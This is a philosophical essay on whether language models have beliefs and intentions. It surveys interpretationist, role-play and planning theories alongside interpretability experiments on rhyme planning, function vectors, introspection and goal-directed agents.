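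For Dennett, data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by recording every bit. The rules of Conway's Game of Life don't mention gliders, but someone who refused to talk about them would miss something true about the grid. He thought the same of the mind. Anyone who knows that Tom intends to buy bread can predict that he will set out before six, take another street if his usual one is closed, and try the supermarket if the baker has sold out. His muscles would move differently in each case, but his intention would be the same.

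Fodor drew a stronger conclusion than Dennett from our success in predicting what people do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He thought these predictions succeed because beliefs and desires are distinct structures in the brain that cause behaviour. If so, a machine could behave just as predictably without having either, provided that something else inside it produced the behaviour. On Dennett's view, a machine whose behaviour has the right pattern does have beliefs and desires.

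### Davidson's stricter conditions

Donald Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he would have denied that the chess program has intentions. In essays of the 1970s and 1980s he argued that having one belief requires having many related ones. Tom can't believe that the bakery closes at six unless he also believes that a bakery is a shop, that shops have doors, that six comes after five, and much else, because without these it would be unclear what his belief was about. The program may be said to believe that the knight attacks its queen, but it has no beliefs about knights or queens apart from their moves and value.

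Davidson also held that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs. To believe something, he argued, a creature must understand that it could be wrong, and it gets that idea from comparing what it says with what others say about the same things. It follows that dogs have no beliefs, which most readers find unacceptable. The stalking cat that Anscombe credits with an intention it cannot express would have no such intention on Davidson's account.

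Language models do surprisingly well on these conditions, and if they fail any, they fail ones that a dog would meet. A model can connect bakeries with doors, bread and rent, and it can often explain what somebody else meant by an ambiguous remark. But Davidson also thought that what a speaker means depends partly on objects that the speaker and the interpreter both respond to, and a model trained only on text shares few of those with anyone. He also required a speaker's beliefs to be fairly consistent, because otherwise the interpreter has no reason to ascribe one belief rather than its opposite.

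### Whether language models act steadily enough

Intentions easily explain some of what models do. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a model that produced the new name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If the model intended the two names to be equivalent, that would explain why it used the new one as it did and predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald grant that many other explanations are possible.

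One example is not enough for an interpretationist, however. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. A system cannot have one without the other, so a network with an excellent internal map but haphazard behaviour would have neither beliefs nor desires.

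Goldstein and Levinstein consider it a weak objection that a system that only produces text can hardly act. People now do much of their work and other activities by typing, and nobody would deny that a person who could only type has beliefs and desires. Some models also control machines. Google's PaLM-E, which joined a language model to a robot arm, could pick out and lift a bag of crisps when someone asked for it in words.

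Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence from games comes from Mei and colleagues, who had two versions of ChatGPT play several games, including the Ultimatum Game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The older version, ChatGPT-3, tended to make higher offers if it had earlier played the responder. ChatGPT-4 did not change its offers after playing the responder, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had earlier played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory when dealing with other agents.

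That reading is generous. The results show that earlier play changed later play in an orderly way. But accounts of people playing these games are common in print, and a model that continued such accounts might plausibly shift its offers in the same way without caring about the money. They therefore have good reason to call the evidence no more than suggestive.

Coding agents are better evidence. They write programs, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, often after setting down a list of steps. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a fault is in a certain file and intends to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

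- A user sets the agent's goals, so its apparent desires depend on instructions.
- Each session starts from nothing, so no lasting body of beliefs builds up.
- Training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape what it does, and no single ordering of goals stands behind them.

A system can have intentions even if someone else gave it its goals, just as a builder who is told what to build still intends to build it. Lack of long-term memory doesn't rule out intentions either. A man with no memory of yesterday can intend to finish his crossword today, and agents that keep notes do carry something over. Inconsistent behavior is a more serious problem. If a system's behavior really is inconsistent, predictions based on its goals will keep failing, and the interpretationist will no longer have a reason to ascribe goals to it.

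They suggest that the matter would be decided by research on how a model's strategy holds up when the prompt changes. An experimenter could describe the same game in twenty different ways, keeping the rules and the sums of money fixed. If the model kept making similar offers, or changed them for reasons that a sensible player would recognise, its behaviour would support the claim that it has an aim. People also respond to wording, so the model should be compared with human players rather than with perfect consistency.

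### Starting from what anyone can see

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from simple observations, for example that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They think it is a mistake to start from the view discussed here, or to take an existing theory of belief and check whether ChatGPT meets its conditions. On their account, abilities like answering questions are connected, so a system that has one also has others. Answering a question involves having some view about the answer, and suggesting a restaurant involves trying to do something by suggesting it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions.

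Many people will object that the system is only predicting words. Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy, and Cappelen and Dever call it the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed cotton and linen, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic might add that word prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. And if the sceptic doesn't count understanding and answering among the things to be explained, he is assuming his conclusion.

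They also reject the argument that a system's silly mistakes show it has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

Both replies are good, but they only remove objections. The positive argument depends on the opening observation, and a sceptic will instead say that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris", which would have been an answer if a person had written it. In ordinary speech, a pocket calculator that displays 56 when someone keys in 7 × 8 has also given the right answer. Cappelen and Dever can point out that ChatGPT does far more, since it also explains, corrects itself and takes up follow-up questions. But they are then appealing to the range and order of its behaviour, which is what Goldstein and Levinstein wanted to measure.

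### Thermostats and lookup tables

An old complaint about interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs and intentions to too many things. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that it is 18, and turns on the boiler for that reason. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the view is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes.

Interpretationists can answer that ascribing intentions to a system is justified only if it has some advantage over a description that leaves them out. Ascribing wants and beliefs to a thermostat has none, because "It closes a switch below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts the thermostat better. This reply doesn't exclude a chess program, where the intentional stance saves a great deal of work. Dennett was content with that result. He wrote that his view "embraces the broadest liberalism" and accepted that it would offend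 a few intuitions.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, prefers to treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others. A chess program's states concern one board, while a language model has states about almost everything people write about and can combine them in new ways. This approach doesn't require finding the exact point between a thermostat and a person at which beliefs begin. But the question of whether a system intends something may often have no yes-or-no answer, which is awkward for anyone who has to reach a verdict.

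Ned Block's 1981 objection is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It might behave exactly like an intelligent person, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If he is right, the same is true of intention.

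Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each of a hundred points in a conversation, it would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, because interpretationists claim to say what having an intention consists in, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. A better answer is that the best explanation of the machine's replies mentions its programmers. It prints a joke because somebody thought the joke would fit there, much as a recorded announcement expresses the intentions of whoever recorded it. But this answer doesn't cover a table of replies that came about by pure chance. An interpretationist must either say that this table has intentions or admit that its internal workings matter, and most people would choose the second.

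The objection does not apply to actual language models, because they do more than look things up. Othello has four possible opening moves, and researchers trained a version of the Othello network without any games that began with one of them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it played just as well in games that began with that move. They also describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it memorised its examples, so it answered those perfectly but did poorly on new sums. Later in training it learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. Some of what models produce is surely memorised, but a lookup table could not have done either of these things.

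### Aims that change with the prompt

The third difficulty is the instability observed in models' behavior. A model may behave quite differently if a user slightly rewords a request, and it will argue the other side if she tells it to. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

They offer two replies. One is that the model has a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, even though what it says changes, and that when it contradicts itself it is saying things it does not believe. This reply needs independent support, because a hidden aim could be made to fit any behaviour. It does make predictions, however. A model that aims above all to please should agree with a user who is plainly wrong, so each time it corrects such a user, we have some evidence against the hypothesis.

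Defenders of this view also reply that each session produces a separate agent. The agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that Monday's agent wrote. This removes the contradiction, but it means that the intention belongs to the agent in a particular session rather than to the model.

### Authors and characters

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) offers an explanation of why the aims change. Developers train a model on text from millions of people with incompatible beliefs and purposes. To predict how a page will continue, it helps to work out who is writing and why. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these representations then affect the next words as an author's own state of mind would.

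He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with a type B author, and the rest only with a type O author. A simple probe of the network's activity at the fifth word or symbol of an article identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

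He found similar effects in work on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether a review was favourable, with 92 per cent accuracy on film reviews, and they could make the network write praise or complaint by setting that unit to a high or low value. Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 per cent of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories, although neither prompt revealed any answers.

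These systems are old and small by present standards, and Andreas says that the experiments find only limited aspects of belief and intention. The encyclopedia network has a model of several agents and can imitate any of them, but he says the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

A novelist writing about a murderer also represents his intention to poison his aunt, and that representation guides her sentences, but she does not intend to poison anyone. So a system can represent an intention, and even have its output shaped by that representation, without having the intention itself. The novelist does intend to write the book, but it is much less clear that a language model has any comparable intention of its own.

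### Role-play and the missing actor

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has long urged caution about describing systems this way. When people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, everyone takes this as a figure of speech. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) worried that people are almost overwhelmingly tempted to mean such descriptions literally when they talk about language models, although he did not rule out that a system built on one could deserve them. A year later, he and his colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. A user can then say that the character wants to help her, and predict its replies on that basis, without supposing that anything really wants to help her. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe.

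The proposal handles some cases very well. In 2025 the developer Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The announcement is easy to understand as something a human shopkeeper might say, but it fails as a report of an intention because the system had no body or any other means of carrying it out.

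Shevlin places role-play between two other frameworks. On the "mindless machines" view, ascribing mental states to language models is both false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, the ascriptions are false but useful. Shevlin leans towards a third view, on which models are "minimal cognitive agents" that may have beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind, but probably not pains or emotions. He calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because people apply them based on steady patterns of behaviour and care little about the mechanism. He calls nausea "deep" because it involves particular bodily processes.

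Shevlin's main objection to the view that models merely play roles is that a role needs an actor. An audience can predict how an angry character will behave because a real person intends to portray anger. If nothing in the machine has intentions, something else must explain why predictions that treat it as having them succeed. The model might simply be combining fragments of human writing. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early models, which often changed voice, but not current assistants, which keep a consistent personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems. Shanahan and his colleagues also recognise the difficulty.

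It does not refute them outright, because training could build a stable character into a network without building in an actor, and that stability would explain the predictions. But the character's aims would then be the most stable thing in the system, and an interpretationist would have every reason to count them as real.

Stage acting also differs from a language model's role-play in its effects. An actor who plays a murderer uses a blunt knife, so nobody is killed. But when a model working inside an agent plays a character who deletes files and writes the command to delete one, the software runs the command and the file is deleted.

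### Which thing has the intention

Suppose a chatbot spends an afternoon arguing a user out of a bad investment, and an intention to dissuade her best explains what it says. The network is a poor candidate for having that intention, because the same weights are used in thousands of other conversations at that moment, and in one of them they may be producing a sales pitch for the same investment.

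Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix means that these states fit the entity's behaviour, and leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in several countries may store and update the cart, but the shopper deals with a single cart that keeps what she puts in it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account explains the mechanics but leaves out the experience of talking to such an entity.

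Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, and only a written record connects them. He compares this to a patient seeing a new doctor who has read the old doctor's notes. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of one model are more alike than two doctors, because the copies have the same dispositions throughout. They admit that this argument fails when a service sends hard questions to a larger model. Their main reply is therefore that the character is in the conversation, not where Birch looks for it. The user and the model each keep predicting what the other will do, and Keeling and Street argue that the character's beliefs and desires are real patterns in that exchange.

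Keeling and Street's test case is a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. One can predict a good deal from the Queen's hatred of interruptions, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because a simpler and more robust explanation needs only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, instead of four. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's character can have intentions only if no equally good explanation refers to aims of the model behind it. They think there is no such explanation. But if training turns out to give models aims that stay the same across characters, the intentions would belong to the model rather than the character, as they belong to Roberta rather than the Queen.

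An agent's intention might also belong to the whole arrangement of model, notes, tools and loop. Suppose the software switches an agent to a cheaper model partway through repairing a program, and the new model reads the notes and continues the repair. Anyone who predicted that the agent would get the failing test to pass can still expect it to, so on an interpretationist view the intention belonged to the whole arrangement. If the new model had instead abandoned the repair and started tidying the comments, it would be better to attribute the intention to the old model. An engineer can test this by swapping one part at a time and checking whether the agent still pursues the same aim.

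## The view that intentions are commitments to plans, and what has been found inside language models

Michael Bratman's planning theory, which he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Part of what makes it an intention is that it persists, as an AI agent's aim does when an engineer replaces the agent's model during a repair and the repair continues. An intention also plays particular roles in its holder's thinking, so researchers can look inside a machine for a state that plays those roles.

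### One week in July

Priya has a week of leave in July. She would love to walk in the Norwegian mountains, and also to lie on a beach in Croatia. She can't do both in a week, but it isn't irrational to want both. In March she decides on Norway.

Her intention settles the conflict between the two desires. She may still want the beach, and may sometimes want it more than the mountains, but she no longer treats the destination as an open question.

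The intention also resists reconsideration. When a colleague shows her photographs of Split, she does not start comparing the two countries again. She would reconsider if she broke her ankle or the mountain huts closed. Bratman thought people have habits about when to reopen a question, and that such a habit is reasonable if it serves them well in the long run, even if it sometimes makes them keep to a plan they would have changed if they had reconsidered it.

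Someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. Priya's plan to go to Norway in July is very incomplete, and she has to fill it in as the date approaches. She needs flights by May, boots by June, and someone to feed the cat before she leaves. If July comes and she has neither booked anything nor given up the idea, she is being irrational in a way that someone who merely wanted to go is not.

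Her intention also rules out incompatible plans. If her manager mentions a course in Leeds that same week, she doesn't weigh the course against the mountains, because she has already planned that week. She can't sensibly intend to catch the Tuesday ferry either if she believes it has stopped running. Her intentions have to fit together with one another and with what she believes.

Bratman thought people need such states because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their future selves. For example, Priya's friend Jonas can book his own flight in April because he can count on what she will do in July.

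People often fall short of these standards, and a woman who forgets to book her flight may still have intended to go. But if a system dropped its plans at random and kept taking on incompatible ones, there would be little reason to say it had plans at all.

Bratman also distinguished intending to do something from aiming at it. He imagined an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, trying in each to hit a target with a missile. The games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and he knows this. It makes sense for him to try for both, since that improves his chances of hitting one. But if he intended to hit both, his intentions would conflict with his beliefs. Bratman concluded that the man intends to hit neither target, although he aims at each, and that if he hits one he does so intentionally. He called the state that guides each hand a "guiding desire". Something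 similar may happen in language models, which can be pushed towards several incompatible words at once.

### Commitment written into programs

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's theory into a formal logic, in a paper called *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. Its central notion is the *persistent goal*. Slightly simplified, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* when

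BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*)].

The agent believes that *p* is not yet true, has the goal that *p* become true later (◇*p*), and will not give up that goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be (□¬*p*).

An agent with only goals of this kind would be a fanatic. Suppose Priya chose to go to Norway to celebrate Jonas's birthday, and Jonas drops out. She would have to keep trying to get there. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a kind of goal that depends on a reason, and the agent may drop the goal on learning that the reason no longer holds. In their logic, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing that it was about to do it. They included the belief to rule out success by accident.

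Their definition also separates what someone intends from what she only expects to result. Priya believes that her six o'clock flight will make her lose a night's sleep. Losing sleep is part of every future she has chosen, so it counts as one of her goals in their logic, but not as a persistent goal. If she finds an evening flight, she will happily sleep rather than look for another way to stay awake.

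Engineers built programs on similar lines, known as belief-desire-intention or BDI programs. An early one was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and his colleagues applied to diagnosing faults on the Space Shuttle. A BDI program that booked Priya's holiday would repeat a loop like this:

1. It reads its inputs and updates its beliefs. Priya has leave from 6 to 12 July and no ticket.
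2. It lists the options that its beliefs and its desires suggest.
3. It discards options that clash with its existing intentions, chooses among the rest, and adds its choice to a store of intentions.
4. It looks in a library of recipes, which programmers wrote, for a way to achieve what it has chosen.
5. It carries out the next step of the recipe.
6. It checks whether the goal has been reached, has become impossible or has lost its point. If so, it drops the intention. Otherwise it keeps the intention and starts the loop again.

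If the airline cancels the flight, the recipe fails, but the program keeps the intention in its store and looks for another recipe, perhaps a train and a ferry.

Designers still have to decide how often the program should reconsider its plans. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which finished a plan before thinking again, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when their simulated world changed slowly, and the cautious ones when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's claim that a habit of reconsidering should be judged by how well it works over many cases.

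The word "intention" in the code is not evidence that the program has intentions. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assumed that the program understood. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The BDI program passes that test fairly well. Whatever its store of intentions is called, it maintains goals through setbacks, prompts a search for means and excludes conflicting options, though only within a narrow domain. The program's claim to content is weaker, because the programmers use the string "Oslo" for the city, but nothing the program has learned connects the two. So the stored state plays much of the role of an intention, but arguably has only derived intentionality.

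Language models present the opposite difficulty. There is a good case that some of their learned states have content, as the Othello network's did, but it is unclear whether any of those states plays the role of an intention. The label "intention" can mislead here too. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for a model's whole internal state before it emits a token, including its parameters, stored context and retrieved memories, while stating that it does not mean to suggest models think as people do. Under that definition, every language model has an intention before it writes anything, so the definition does not answer Bratman's question.

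### Five marks of an intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looked for learned states that do play the role. In his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* he uses five marks, drawing heavily on Bratman for the last two. He explains them in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*:

- Directive function: the state's job is to bring something about rather than to record how things are.
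- Distance in time: it can concern the far future, as an intention to retire at 65 does, as well as the next second.
- Abstraction: it can leave details open. Someone who intends to find a well-paid job has not yet chosen an employer.
- Commitment: it settles on one of several incompatible options and is not reopened without good reason.
- Planning: it prompts further intentions about means and rules out others that conflict with it.

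Williams does not offer these features as a definition, and he thinks a state could have some without the others. In his abstract, on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, he calls the result "mixed", saying that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

His first candidate is the *function vector*. If someone gives a language model the words "hot, cold, tall, short, early", it will probably continue with "late", although nobody has told it to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Eric Todd and colleagues investigated how models do this. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They picked out the heads that contributed most to success at the task, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added the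 averages together. The resulting list of numbers is the function vector for "give the opposite". When researchers add it to the model's activity as the model reads only the word "common", the model tends to answer "rare". Other vectors make it translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital. To some extent, researchers can add vectors together to trigger a more complex task.

A function vector causes behaviour, so it has at least the beginnings of directive function. It also looks abstract, because a model can satisfy "give the opposite" with many different words. But in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions, when extracted from differently worded tasks such as open questions and multiple-choice questions. They also found more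 stable representations of the concepts, but these were not the ones driving the model's performance. Priya's intention to go to Norway is the same whether she books by telephone or online. A model that seems to have a single aim of giving opposites may have several, one for each way of asking.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Williams's other candidate comes from work that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the developer Anthropic published in 2025. They replaced parts of a model with stand-ins trained to give nearly the same outputs with far fewer active elements. Many of these elements, called *features*, correspond to a recognisable concept. An *output feature* pushes the model towards a particular word.

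The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model had a rhyme in mind before it began the second line, rather than looking for one when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

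This is much better evidence of planning than function vectors provide. The target is several words away, and it affects the words before it as well as the ending. Williams also points to something like the step from end to means, in which a feature for rhyming with "it" activates the features for suitable words. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports his finding that such states can concern output at least ten tokens later. That is still a very short time compared with March to July.

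Whether a state has a directive function depends on what "function" means. In one sense, a state's function is whatever it contributes to the system. In a stricter sense, the state must have been selected for making that contribution, as hearts were for pumping blood. Pretraining may have favoured the "rabbit" feature because it helped to predict other people's text, and its power to steer the model's own writing could be a side effect. Posttraining that rewards text the model has generated, however, can select a state for what it makes the model write. Williams therefore thinks that some models may have directive states in the stricter sense while others do not. He adds that the same feature can be active while a model is only reading a prompt, when there is no output for it to direct.

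Williams finds that the biggest shortfall is in commitment. When "rabbit" becomes active, so do other possible endings, including "habit", and they all influence what comes next. Over repeated runs, some lines may end with a different word. He concludes that the features bias the model towards outcomes without settling on one, and suspects this is common in an architecture that always has many features active at once.

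The model at the line break resembles Bratman's video-game player, who aims at two targets and intends to hit neither in particular, but the comparison holds only for that moment. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" fits and "habit" hardly does, so the choice is settled before the last word. People may also have several endings in mind when they begin a sentence, so having more than one candidate at the start doesn't show whether the model commits to an ending. To find out, researchers would need to follow the candidates through the line and see whether one becomes dominant early enough to control the rest of the wording, or whether the wording simply leaves fewer and fewer options.

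### How far ahead other models plan

Hanna and Ameisen proposed a stricter test of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They require a model's representation of a future word or concept to cause the model both to produce that word (*forward planning*) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). They point out that being able to read a future word from a model's activity is not enough, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable but isn't planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin early on, but it would write "is" in any case, so the representation has not shaped the words in between.

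Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer "accountant" needs "an" before it, so the model has to take account of a word it has not yet written. Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, the smallest always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Turning off its features for words like "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an". Where models had failed, making these features five times as strong greatly improved their choices. Much of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, which suggests that the features for the planned word work largely through others that select the article.

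This is a kind of planning, but only one word ahead. Given 985 opening lines of couplets, the larger Qwen models produced a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning in how they composed the line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Most of the open models it examined, including Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, still relied on the last word of the first line while writing the second. Information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break, but these models did not depend on it. They seem to have used the first line to get the sound they had to match, instead of carrying a chosen word forward.

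*What's the plan?* (2026), on the other hand, reports evidence of both forward and backward planning in 23 open models, using rhymes and questions whose answers require a particular article. Part of the disagreement may be about degree, since choosing "an" because "elephant" will follow takes much less planning than composing a line to end in "rabbit". Either way, the Anthropic result does not show that language models in general plan whole lines.

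Models that write out their reasoning do not obviously plan much further ahead internally. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers tried to predict up to eight coming tokens from a model's internal state. Their five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two steps, but longer foresight appeared only in tasks with regular patterns. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a similarly short range in models asked to produce random sequences. As the models' own outputs accumulated, however, their internal activity became a much better predictor of later outputs, with the share of variation explained rising to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1 for a Qwen model.

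Some of a model's steadiness may come from text it has already written. That needn't rule out an intention, since Priya also relies on her diary. But a diary entry supports an intention only if its owner treats the matter as settled. To test whether an agent that keeps notes does this, an experimenter could add to the notes halfway through a task. In one run she could add an attractive but irrelevant alternative, like the photographs of Split, and in another she could add news that makes the plan unworkable, like the broken ankle. On Bratman's view, an agent with an intention should usually ignore the alternative and respond to the news. An agent that abandoned its plan in both cases would lack commitment, and one that persisted in both would be carrying out fixed steps regardless of circumstances.

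### Whether a model can tell what it meant to say

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic inserted concepts into their models to test whether a model has any direct access to its own states, like the access Anscombe thought people have to their own actions. To get a pattern for "bread", they recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. They could then add the pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation.

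In one experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It therefore had some access to its internal state, though it missed most injections.

A second experiment bears more directly on intention. The model read a sentence and was asked to say the first word that came to mind, but the researchers replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". They then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When they inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the answer, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Inserting the pattern later, while the model read their question,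 did not have a similar effect. They tried 50 combinations of sentence and word, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model was using something from its earlier activity, not just rereading the conversation and guessing. But this process may be quite simple. The researchers suggest that a mechanism inside the model compares the word that appeared with the word it had been about to produce. They call the latter an "intention" because, when a model is writing, its prediction of the next word determines what it is likely to write. Such a state can direct the next word without being part of a plan, and on its own it doesn't show that the model settles on something well in advance or resists reconsidering it.

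It also falls short of Anscombe's practical knowledge, because the planted pattern did not cause "bread" to appear. The researchers had put the word there themselves, but the model still claimed it. People can make a similar mistake. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped photographs of faces that participants had chosen, and many participants explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Such mistakes show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of an earlier intention, but they do not show that people never know what they intend, and the model's mistake does not show that it never does either.

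### A map and a route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that was shown its goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model could move up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

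The model chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just repeating moves that suited one layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. This looks like what Bratman requires of someone who intends an end, which is that they also settle on the means to it.

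The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent now had no reason to collect the key, just as Priya would have no reason to buy walking boots if she had switched to the beach. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When the researchers offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key, the agent collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with goals because people so often collect keys in games. If so, some of what looks like choosing means to an end is a learned tendency to collect keys.

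They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, but often not on the right square. Depending on the size of the grid, between 42 and 74 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An agent that makes a wrong move because it misjudges where the goal is may still be trying to reach it.

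These percentages should be read with some caution, because even a random wrong move will sometimes suit an inaccurate map. In most conditions, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the reconstruction captures what guided the moves. Arghal and colleagues think the probes may have lost information by reducing a blurred position to a single square. Unlike the Othello researchers, they did not edit the map to see whether the moves changed, and they leave the causal question to future work.

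Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe got the first four moves right in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because a route across an open grid often repeats the same move. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (54 per cent, up from 40) but worse at predicting four in a row (9 per cent, down from 13). If the agent had used the reasoning to settle on a route, the whole route should, if anything, have become more predictable. The agent can look at the grid again after every move, so it may not need to remember a route. The results are better evidence that it steers towards the goal than that it commits itself to a particular route.

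### Whether one can find an intention without watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify attitudes by finding an internal state and comparing it with a list of features, as Williams does. They argue that the same state may fit several attitudes, which can be distinguished only by observing behaviour in varied circumstances. For example, a barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide what she says in court, but they lead her to act differently at home or when the stakes change. A probe that finds a state marking "innocent" as true would not show whether that state is belief or acceptance.

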